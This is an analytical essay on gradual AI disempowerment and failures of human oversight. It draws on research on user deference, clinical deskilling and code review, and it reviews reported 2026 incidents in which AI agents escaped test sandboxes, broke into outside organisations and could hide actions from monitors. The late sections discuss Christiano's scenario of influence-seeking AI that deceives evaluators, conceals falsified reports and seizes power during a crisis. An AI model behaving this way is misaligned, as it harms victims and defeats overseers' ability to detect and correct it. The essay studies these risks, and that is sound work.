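Competition explains why everyone in Critch's story buys the software, but not fully why they all die. An automated company that faithfully served its shareholders could be just as efficient and trade in the same web, and its shareholders would presumably pay a good deal to protect the oxygen they breathe. The software in the story doesn't do what its owners want, because the companies' real objectives are opaque networks of parameters, tuned to whatever was productive when the software was new. Faithful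 companies could still do some damage together, as polluters do when each adds only a little. But governments have dealt with some kinds of pollution, and they would have a far stronger reason to protect the oxygen supply.

### Misaligned machines or powerful people

Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, makes a similar criticism of the whole thesis in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (August 2025). He argues that its convincing versions either rely on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated in a few people. He accepts that culture would lose an important safeguard once human labour stopped mattering. He also accepts that markets and politics could strip most people of influence without anyone plotting it, but he doubts that everyone would lose influence this way.

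Davidson argues that human owners of capital would stay rich. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to these owners. If AI systems do earn wages, their numbers can grow so fast that competition may push their wages down to the cost of running them, leaving them nothing to save. Governments can tax anything they earn above that. As the main customers, human owners would also still decide what kind of culture is profitable. A few dozen people at the top of the leading states and AI companies would hold formal power and have capable AI systems to carry out their wishes. Davidson guesses that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

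He also objects to treating every handover of decisions as a loss. He argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that well-aligned AI might govern in their interests much better than they do. He compares keeping humans in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions.

Kulveit replied that much depends on what "aligned" means. He concedes the point if it means that AI does what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. But he thinks his thesis holds under a more ordinary meaning, roughly that AI does what its developer wants and approves of, and settles conflicts between those wants tolerably well.

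Davidson's main question is whom the systems are aligned to. If a government's AI systems are loyal to the state as an institution, the officials nominally in charge may come to approve whatever the systems propose. If the systems are loyal to the president personally, a republic has become something like a dictatorship, and both the state and its citizens would resist the change. He asked why leaders wouldn't see the first outcome coming and adjust the systems' goals. He also asked why a system loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's official aims, such as protecting its people.

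Kulveit and Davidson also disagreed about money. Kulveit pointed out that shares and tax revenue are worth something only while the state enforces property rights and collects taxes, so people would depend on the state more than they do now. Davidson thought they already depended on it completely. Someone replied on Kulveit's behalf that a worker who loses all her savings can earn more, but a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. This is a good answer, because people would lose the wages that let them recover from a mistake or a theft. Income from capital gives them less to fall back on, even if it is larger.

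Kulveit thought Davidson was treating people's preferences as fixed, when culture largely creates them. For example, people with almost no money can use social media to influence what the world's richest man thinks. Davidson answered that humans would own the AI systems that produced the culture. But humans also own today's clickbait businesses, and many of those owners are content to produce whatever gets attention.

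One of Kulveit's co-authors added that the danger doesn't have to start with the economy. People might come to believe that they should hand power to AI as fast as possible, and act on that belief while they were still rich. Davidson accepted that ordinary competition could push culture in this direction, but he would still describe it as pressure to hand power to misaligned AI.

Davidson also tried to construct the strongest version of the thesis. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries, with AI systems that don't seek power but don't serve people very well either. To compete, people have to use systems that give them a little value and spend more than 99 per cent of the resources on the systems' own aims. People adopt ideologies that excuse this. Hardly anyone dies, so nobody has a strong selfish reason to stop it. He found this more convincing than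 he had expected, but doubted that such half-aligned systems would last. Millions of AI researchers would be working on alignment for years, and he reasoned that they would improve it unless they were misaligned enough to sabotage the work, which would be the familiar danger of power-seeking AI. He acknowledged that alignment might keep getting harder as systems became more capable.

Davidson seems right that it is much easier to argue that most people would lose power than that everyone would. Someone with no shares and no political office might not care much about the difference, but it affects whether the loss is permanent. A small ruling group could still change course if it wanted to, even if nobody else could force it to.

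### How kings lost their power

Kulveit uses the British monarchy to illustrate how people can gradually lose power. Medieval kings had a lot of say over customs duties and could spend the proceeds. The government still collects taxes and does many other things in the king's name, but today's king has hardly any say in such matters. Kulveit suggests that people might similarly keep formal authority over automated institutions while having little influence over them.

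A reader objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, and James II was overthrown. The American colonies broke away by force, and French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI. After that, British monarchs gave up their remaining power when Parliament asked, and kept their lives and castles. The equivalent for AI would be violent takeovers in some countries followed by bloodless surrenders in the rest, which is close to the usual takeover story.

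Another example from the same discussion supports Kulveit's argument better. Most of the best writers and philosophers were not kings or great nobles, but some argued for giving ordinary people more power and sincerely convinced some of the aristocrats who read them. AI systems that wrote most of what people read might similarly argue for their own authority. However, the French court put up with Voltaire's hostility partly because equally witty flatterers were scarce. AI would make witty writing plentiful, so people who preferred writing that took their side could easily find it, even if its backers paid for only one per cent of the total.

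Another reader thought that medieval kings had never been as powerful as they claimed. The lords tolerated them because a royal court could settle disputes between lords with relatively little bloodshed. When later kings did become as powerful as they claimed, they were no longer useful to the lords in this way.

The history can include both violence and gradual loss. After Parliament had beaten two kings, later kings had good reason to avoid a third contest, so they could gradually lose their powers without one. But the comparison is weak support for gradual disempowerment, because the people who took power from the kings wanted it and had armies. Kulveit and colleagues need a case in which people lose power although nobody is trying to take it. The oil states come closer, since citizens there can lose bargaining power simply because the government has found another source of money.

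### Advisers who tell the truth

If alignment works, leaders could ask their AI systems where events were heading and get an honest answer. Davidson thinks this is a serious problem for the thesis. Presidents and company heads would learn that they were about to lose power, and they would want to keep it. Only a few of them would have to agree on a response. Cooperation would also be easier because they would deal with each other repeatedly, so anyone who cheated could expect retaliation. In the worst case, they could shelter somewhere safe while their AI delegates competed, and control the proceeds afterwards.

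In reply, one participant asked why political leaders so often appoint or listen to bad advisers today. Good advice is already available to them, but they have to recognise it and want to hear it. A superintelligent adviser would help only leaders who consulted it and believed it.

Davidson's own attempt to defend the thesis gives a reason why AI systems might not usefully warn people. AI companies could find that truthful systems make them look bad, for example by listing the harm their products do. Customers may prefer systems that flatter them and their political side, and governments may want systems that justify existing policies. If every large developer responds to this demand, the systems give no warning. If a few still sell truthful systems, most people treat the warnings as attacks. Davidson doubts the pressure would be strong enough to cause this. Developers have to make AI truthful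 wherever customers can check the answers, and that truthfulness may carry over to other questions. Developers' employees would also want honest systems for internal use.

Leaders might also believe the warning and carry on anyway. The co-author who disputed Davidson's view of culture imagined someone accepting a hundred years of wealth and power followed by an AI takeover. The more people accept such bargains, the harder it is for anyone else to refuse, because those who hold back lose ground. Even if all leaders wanted to stop, they would have to agree on how to divide the benefits of stopping, and there may be no obviously fair way to do so. Countries might refuse to let foreign AI systems inspect their own, and then nobody could verify a deal.

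Honest advice would probably work better against absolute disempowerment than against relative disempowerment. A warning that people will starve gives them a clear reason to act, but as one participant in the discussion suggested, it is easier to ignore a warning that a comfortable future will be much worse than it could have been. The objection therefore makes extinction through this route look less likely, but humanity could still quite possibly end up rich and largely powerless.

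Davidson also argues that most of the work on a gradual problem can wait until it has begun, because the problem will then be easier to understand and AI can help solve it. This is sensible unless the ability to respond is among the first things people lose.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some early evidence about how individuals defer to AI. It analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

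They defined a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Losing a skill does not count by itself. Someone who relies on satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars may be just as able to live as they wish.

The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what a person truly valued, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They looked for conversations that could distort the user's picture of reality, and for ones in which the user handed over moral judgements or actions that depended on personal values. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations and a more capable one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

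Severe cases were rare. The most common type, severe potential to distort reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1,100 in the sample. In some of these, Claude told users that their suspicions of being stalked or their claims to be prophets were "CONFIRMED". Each of the other two types occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Sharma and colleagues calculate that at 100 million conversations a day, the most common type alone would occur about 76,000 times.

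About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some type, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use. In some of the relationship conversations, users asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner, sent its words unchanged and came back for the next message. A few later expressed regret, saying things like "it wasn't me".

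The researchers found signs that distorted beliefs had taken hold in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and signs of actions that didn't fit the user's values in 0.018 per cent. These are probably underestimates, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never go back and say so.

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three types of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. The share fell well below average only when there were signs, often including regret, that users had acted or judged against their own values. People seem to notice when a message they sent didn't sound like them, but not when they have come to believe something false. Training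 on such ratings may therefore reward AI behaviour that could disempower users, much as OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings probably contributed to GPT-4o's flattery. However, the ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

In the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but it stayed below 10 per cent. Sharma and colleagues could not establish why it rose. The release of new Claude models may have contributed, but users may also have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Complaints about simple mistakes may also have fallen as models made fewer of them, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the sample.

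The study looked at single chats and found the potential for disempowerment concentrated in those about personal matters, whereas the gradual disempowerment thesis of Kulveit and colleagues concerns institutions that stop needing people. Sharma and colleagues suggest a link between the two through teams of humans and AI systems. If such teams outcompete people working alone, and the people in them tend to go along with the AI, important work might drift away from human values before AI replaces anyone. The study did not test this hypothesis, but it does support a narrower assumption behind the thesis, that people sometimes hand over judgements willingly and are pleased with the result.

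### How much work people already delegate

AI companies have published figures on how much of their own work they delegate to AI. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September 2026, it reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent that February. People still supervise that work, and the ratings behind the figure came from Anthropic's own models. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted.

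AI companies also have a commercial reason to publish impressive numbers about their own products, and they are not typical employers. The share of all American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months on the same Census question, according to figures cited in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. Forecasts of disempowerment that extend these trends also assume that AI will keep improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption that they share.

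Even an accurate figure for delegated work would not measure how much influence people have lost. Compilers, which translate programmers' code into instructions for a processor, have produced nearly all machine code for decades, and programmers still decide what their software does. Likewise, someone who knows what share of the code Claude writes still doesn't know who chose the project, who can reject the result or who could take over if Claude became unavailable. Research that Claude "leads" comes closer to a transfer of influence, because leading involves choosing what to do next, but a supervisor who understands the work and can stop it still controls it.

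*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes a stricter test. People are permanently disempowered only if they have lost the practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and change the arrangements that govern AI, and have no realistic way to regain it. By this test, a company that automated all its programming would not be disempowered if it could still change its AI supplier or hire people again, while one that automated half but could do neither might be closer to losing control.

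Researchers do not yet have a way to measure this loss of influence. Kulveit and colleagues want research to distinguish AI use that strengthens people from AI use that displaces them, and to find the thresholds beyond which human influence is badly compromised. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that gradual disempowerment lacks a formal framework that clearly defines it, even in the armed forces, where chains of command are explicit. It suggests tracking human control over long periods, because each reduction may be too small to notice before people have given up their authority. Statistics on how much work AI does are much easier to collect, but they don't show whether the people who delegated the work could still spot a serious mistake and take it back.

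## Loss of oversight: whether people can still notice and correct failures

The extra time that a slow failure gives people to learn from it helps only if they remain able to correct mistakes. While they can, a company that doesn't correct a mistake this year can do so next year, and if it never does, a regulator or a competitor may. To correct a failure, people have to notice it, trace its cause, agree to act, and have a working alternative to return to, and they can lose any one of these while keeping the rest.

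### Four abilities

A bank that lets a model approve small loans may never notice if the model starts turning away people who would have repaid, because rejected applicants have no chance to prove the model wrong. While loan officers still decide some cases, the bank can compare their results with the model's. It loses this check when the officers leave or when they start copying the model's answers.

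If the bank does notice that profits are down, it still has to find out why. That is fairly easy when one model makes the decision alone. It is much harder when the model relies on a credit score from one supplier and a fraud warning from another, and both suppliers change their software every month. The managers may blame the economy for a loss that the models caused.

The managers may also find the cause and not fix it. The model might save the bank more in wages than it costs in lost business from good customers, or the managers might fear falling behind other banks while they repair it. More information wouldn't help, because they already know what is wrong.

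Finally, the bank may try to bring back its loan officers and find that they have retired and nobody has trained replacements. A bank can lose the ability to use the old method years before it finds out, since it has no reason to try until the new method fails.

Correction takes all four abilities, so moderate weaknesses add up. Suppose people have a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at each step in any given year, independent of the other steps and years. They then have a 66 per cent chance of correcting a failure each year, and only about one failure in 200 lasts five years. If the chance at each step is 50 per cent, the yearly chance of correction falls to 6 per cent, and 72 per cent of failures last five years. The real share lasting five years would probably be higher, because a bank with no loan officers this year is unlikely to have any next year. Extra time therefore helps a great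 deal while the abilities hold up, but much less once they have decayed.

### Endoscopists who worked with AI

The best-known evidence that working with AI can weaken a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-spotting software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

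Before the software was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 unassisted examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of 648 unassisted examinations. The rate fell by six percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and there was still a drop after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

On days when the software was running, the adenoma detection rate was 25.3 per cent, compared with 28.4 per cent before the doctors had the software, although this difference could be due to chance. A manager who compared only days with and without the software would miss the possible decline and conclude that AI had raised detection by about three points. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some of the benefit in earlier randomised trials arose because doctors in those trials had got worse at working unassisted. If doctors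 do get worse in this way, a hospital can see the loss only if it kept records from before it adopted AI.

The study is weak evidence on its own, as its authors largely acknowledge. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The doctors were therefore seeing different patients, and they may have been more hurried, because examinations rose from 795 in the earlier period to 1,382 in the later one. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, as would happen if those centres' earlier results had been partly luck. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, identified no other study with direct evidence of deskilling.

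A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss in polyp detection. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the percentage of examinations that found a polyp of at least five millimetres. For experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3 per cent at first, 26.7 per cent with AI and 27.2 per cent after its removal. For less experienced doctors, it was 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent. Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last phases.

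When researchers measured the Polish doctors' unassisted work, the doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may therefore be temporary. Their trial can't confirm this because they didn't measure unassisted performance during the AI phase, so they can't tell whether the Norwegians had lost any skill to recover. The experienced Norwegians also got no measurable benefit from the software, so they may have relied on it too little to get worse without it.

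If the loss of skill is temporary, a hospital that switched off its software might have a few bad months and then recover, so working without AI would still be an option. But every doctor in both studies had done at least a hundred colonoscopies before the study began. Doctors who train with AI from the first day may have no earlier skill to recover.

### Code that fewer people read

Software companies keep detailed records of who checks what, which makes it easier to see how much checking people still do. Programmers usually submit a change as a "pull request", and a colleague reads it before the company merges it into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using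 AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

The developers roughly reached the goal after ten months. Each active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90 per cent of them as written by AI. Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

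The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, and the share that people approved without comment stayed at around half. On these figures, for every 100 changes the company made in early 2025, it made about 310 in April 2026. The number that no human had reviewed rose from about 11 to 99, and the number with a human comment rose from about 39 to 65. People were therefore reading more changes carefully than before, but the total number of changes grew faster.

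This shift did not show up in the company's rough measures of quality. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91 to 85 per cent. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature.

These results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but much weaker evidence that people can still spot faults. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it will produce a high merge rate. A revert happens only after somebody has found a problem, so if fewer people look, the revert rate can stay low while faults accumulate. Customers and automated tests also find faults, so a large increase would probably have shown up, but they would not reveal code that works today and will be very hard to change in three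 years. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability.

The company may not have lost much. An automated reviewer might catch mistakes that a tired colleague would miss, and many of the old human reviews had been silent approvals. He and colleagues found that people were just as likely to review AI-written changes as other changes by the same author in the same month, and that the AI-written ones took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to merging.

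However, programmers also learn how a system works by reading each other's changes. When a third of those changes go unread, fewer people can trace a fault later or take over if the AI tools become unavailable. The officer's target counted only merged pull requests, so it measured the extra speed but not this loss of understanding. He and colleagues recommend that companies also set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, and decide in advance which changes can go through without human review.

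### The pauses of 2026

AI developers provided the clearest recent examples of correction. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents when they escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI's technical report and press accounts date the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

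OpenAI then stopped its most advanced models from running in research settings where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and restored each kind of work separately. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy as a further reason for slowing down. Astra was not involved in the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

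OpenAI used to monitor only the work it considered riskiest. It now requires monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. The company began releasing Astra in early September.

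About three weeks after the restart, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again, this time for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, fixed the previously unknown flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, that model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

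The repairs may still be incomplete. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one weakness to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

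On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. In mid-August it maintained that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, said it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

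In these cases all four abilities worked to some extent, and the companies accepted real delays. But conditions were favourable, because each company could decide alone and few outsiders depended on a training run that had not yet produced a model. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that work on customer products continued during the August pause. Switching off a model that hospitals and banks use every day would be much harder. OpenAI did quickly withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o, but it still had the earlier version to restore.

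### Warning shots

A warning shot is a harmful but survivable failure that is visible enough to prompt a response. The Hugging Face attack was one. It happened on a specific date, had a clear victim, embarrassed a company, and was easy for politicians to explain to voters. In August, after similar disclosures by Anthropic and Meta, American lawmakers pushed harder to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article published by Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

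Slow erosion rarely produces such an event. At the company that He and colleagues studied, no single day marked the point at which too few people were reading the code. In September 2026, OpenAI began releasing Astra even though it had found the model's written reasoning substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

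Not every pause depended on an incident. OpenAI slowed work on Astra because of test results, and it had decided beforehand which results would require stronger safeguards. It also reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal tests. Companies could set similar thresholds for the slow erosion of oversight. For example, a company could commit to slowing its use of AI if people reviewed less than 75 per cent of its code. A gradual decline in review would then eventually cross a threshold the company had agreed to act on. However, OpenAI cited both Astra's test results and the Hugging Face attack when it announced the August pause, so it is hard to know whether it would have reacted as strongly to the results without the attack.

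A company can also abandon such a commitment. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise from its safety policy in February 2026 (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy also introduced published safety roadmaps and risk reports, which might help outsiders notice problems, but it became less certain that anyone would act on them. Anthropic still paused some work that summer, after the break-ins had become public. The promise would have mattered more if Anthropic's safeguards had become inadequate without any break-in.

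In Part II of *What failure looks like*, Christiano expects people to know in general terms that AI systems sometimes fail badly. But the overall danger will be hard to estimate and precautions may be expensive, so people may not respond until they get a clear warning shot. If they are good at stopping small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized failure that could serve as that warning.

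Suppose companies let AI agents make purchases, and the agents occasionally send money to the wrong place. Each time, an engineer blocks that type of payment. After a hundred fixes, losses are tiny, and the companies trust the agents with much larger sums. If the agents still have the underlying fault, the first failure the engineers miss could be enormous. Until then, anyone calling for expensive precautions could point only to small problems that had already been solved.

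This doesn't follow if the engineers remove the underlying fault, since the large failure then never happens. In practice, it can be hard to tell whether they have. OpenAI, for instance, based a test on the Hugging Face incident to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its assigned task. Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 per cent of trials, and Astra never did. Astra may have become much more trustworthy in general, or it may mainly have learned to behave well in situations that resemble the incident.

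People can learn from small failures without letting them become disasters. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system through which American pilots and other aviation staff report near misses, so the industry can learn from them. AI companies could likewise publish the small failures they catch, with an estimate of how bad each could have been. This would help people notice failures and trace their causes. It would help less with getting people to agree to act, because near misses seldom frighten them as much as a crash.

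### Ozone and leaded petrol

Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, contributed to two slow industrial harms that had very different outcomes. In 1921 he discovered that a lead compound made engines run more smoothly, and later in the decade he helped develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for refrigerators.

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, before anyone had measured serious damage. In 1985, British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had dropped by more than a third. An American satellite had recorded the same low values, but its software had flagged them as probable errors. Scientists were still arguing about the cause in September 1987, when governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol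 to cut CFC production. Governments later strengthened the treaty to phase out CFCs completely. Scientists expect ozone over most of the world to recover by about 2040.

The danger of leaded petrol was apparent almost immediately. In 1924, five workers died of lead poisoning at a plant in New Jersey, and the manufacturers soon suspended sales. A government committee then found no good reason for a ban, and sales resumed in 1926 with better protection for workers. This response addressed the visible problem of acute poisoning in factories, but not the slower harm from everyone else's low-level exposure. For about forty years, scientists paid by the industry did most of the research on the subject.

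Their leading figure, Robert Kehoe, argued that some lead in the body was normal, and nearly everyone he could have tested had absorbed some. In 1965, the geochemist Clair Patterson estimated that typical Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount. The industry was comparing people with a baseline that had already shifted, like a hospital that has used AI for years. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers were adding to reduce other pollution. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

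Independent scientists worked on ozone from the start, and the Antarctic hole gave the public dramatic evidence of the damage. Both helped, but governments had begun to act before the hole appeared, so it can't fully explain their response. Agreement was also relatively easy because a few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, could expect to sell the replacements. With leaded petrol, by contrast, the companies that profited also supplied most of the evidence, and the harm was a slight loss of intelligence or health that no family could trace to the fuel.

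Even after fifty years of delay, people could still correct the mistake with lead. As Americans burned less leaded fuel, the average amount of lead in their blood fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980. Refineries knew how to make unleaded fuel, and governments could still ban leaded fuel. The endoscopy and code-review studies raise the possibility that delegating work to AI is different because it can weaken the skills needed to reverse it. After an equally long delay, people might understand what had gone wrong but have no one left who could do the work without AI.

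## Gradual accounts that end in a sudden break

In several accounts of AI catastrophe, slow changes leave society fragile, and then a breakdown lasting days or weeks makes recovery impossible. The best-known example is Part II of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, which he describes as "going out with a bang".

### Systems that behave well while it pays

Part II concerns AI systems that try to expand their own influence, as a corrupt official or a company obsessed with growth might. Developers could produce such a system by accident, because training keeps whatever scores well. An influence-seeking system that understands its situation well enough has a reason to score well, since developers give more work and authority to systems that do. Its scores then look the same as those of a system that is only trying to do the job.

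Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seekers. He worries because a great many goals would lead a system to seek influence, while few match what its developers intended. Training changes a system gradually, however, so it might learn to do roughly the right thing before it is clever enough to benefit from seeking influence. But if it still understands the goal imperfectly at that stage, becoming slightly more inclined to seek influence could raise its score as much as understanding the goal slightly better. He finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. He thinks it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers made a serious effort to prevent it.

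In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, he gave an example of how correcting a system could backfire. An AI system manages a company's warehouses, and the company trains it on reports of how well deliveries are going. One week the system falsifies the reports. The company finds out and adds the episode to the training data as an example of bad behaviour. The system might learn to leave the reports alone and concentrate on deliveries, but it might instead learn that if it ever falsifies them again, it must stop anyone from recording the fact, since both lessons fit the data.

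A company could try to prevent this by judging its systems over longer periods. If a system can fool people for a week, the company can wait a month before scoring what it did that week. Christiano expects this to work on every deception people have seen so far, which would make it hard to argue against. It would still miss deceptions that are slower or more elaborate than any before, and those that people discover only after they have lost the power to change the score.

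People could also try to detect influence-seekers and remove them. But rewarding systems for seeming honest gives influence-seekers a reason to seem honest. Detection works only while the inspectors understand more than the systems they inspect do. When people can no longer keep up, they will have to automate the inspections, and training could make the automated inspectors seek influence too.

### The correlated automation failure

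In Christiano's story, influence-seeking systems at first gain influence by being useful, such as by earning money for their owners or giving sensible policy advice. Occasionally one fails badly. An automated company might take its customers' money and disappear, or a law enforcement system might seize resources to stop people from shutting it down. Society survives these failures, as it survives ordinary fraud.

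Eventually, society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems fail at about the same time because their failures share a cause or trigger one another. Until then, a system that misbehaved would probably lose whatever influence it had, but after that point it may gain more by holding on to power through a catastrophe than by continuing to follow human rules.

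Christiano expects a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack to start the breakdown, because society would first become unable to recover when something else had already weakened it. Suppose a country could cope with losing 30 per cent of its automated services in a normal year, but only 10 per cent during a war. If unreliable systems run 15 per cent of those services, the country can survive their failure until a war begins. The war then causes a few systems to fail, which adds to the disruption and puts more systems in conditions unlike anything in their training. Frightened people also make mistakes. People can rebuild after an ordinary disaster, but here they would also face capable systems trying to keep power.

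Christiano adds a version with no visible catastrophe. As armies and government offices become more automated, their leaders depend on a complicated chain of systems to carry out instructions. One day a general gives an order and nothing happens. The general panics and orders a response, but that order has to pass through the same systems. The ignored order only reveals a loss of control that may have happened years earlier.

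This quiet version is close to what he described to Filan as his default picture. He compared humanity to a very rich person whose instructions never seem to lead to anything, and who can't find out what is happening or whom to hold responsible. He expected a quiet drift because he doubted people would push back very hard. He thought violent conflict was more likely if people were unhappy enough to try to turn the systems off. So the same loss of control might look gradual or sudden, depending on whether anybody tries to reverse it.

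### Would the systems all turn at once?

In the comments on *What failure looks like*, the alignment researcher Richard Ngo doubted that influential AI systems would want a catastrophe. He argued that the systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose, so they might police one another and make society sturdier. He pointed out that humanity might already be unable to recover if every world leader launched a coup at the same time, but that this doesn't make simultaneous coups likely.

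Another commenter, Wei Dai, answered with the example of China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power without any strong agreement to act together. He thought today's leaders, especially in rich democracies, refrain from coups mainly because they wouldn't gain much, whereas AI systems might gain a great deal. The systems might expect people to organise and take back lost influence, or see a chance to seize human property during the chaos. People might also hand them more power in the hope of ending the crisis.

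The warlords show that many power grabs can happen at once without a joint plan. But China eventually had a working central government again, so they are a poor example of an irreversible failure. Ngo thought much depended on how powerful each system was. If each had about as much power as a company has today, it would be difficult to assemble a group that could cause a catastrophe while all the others opposed it. If each had as much power as a country, it would be fairly easy.

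When Ngo reread the post later, he lowered his credence in the scenario because he found it too vague. It doesn't specify whether AI systems would need control of armies or basic infrastructure, or how well they would have to cooperate to stop people from dealing with them one at a time. These are serious omissions because society's ability to recover depends on such details. If every automated shop failed, life would be miserable, but people with a loyal army and a working power grid could probably get through it.

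### How long the slow part lasts

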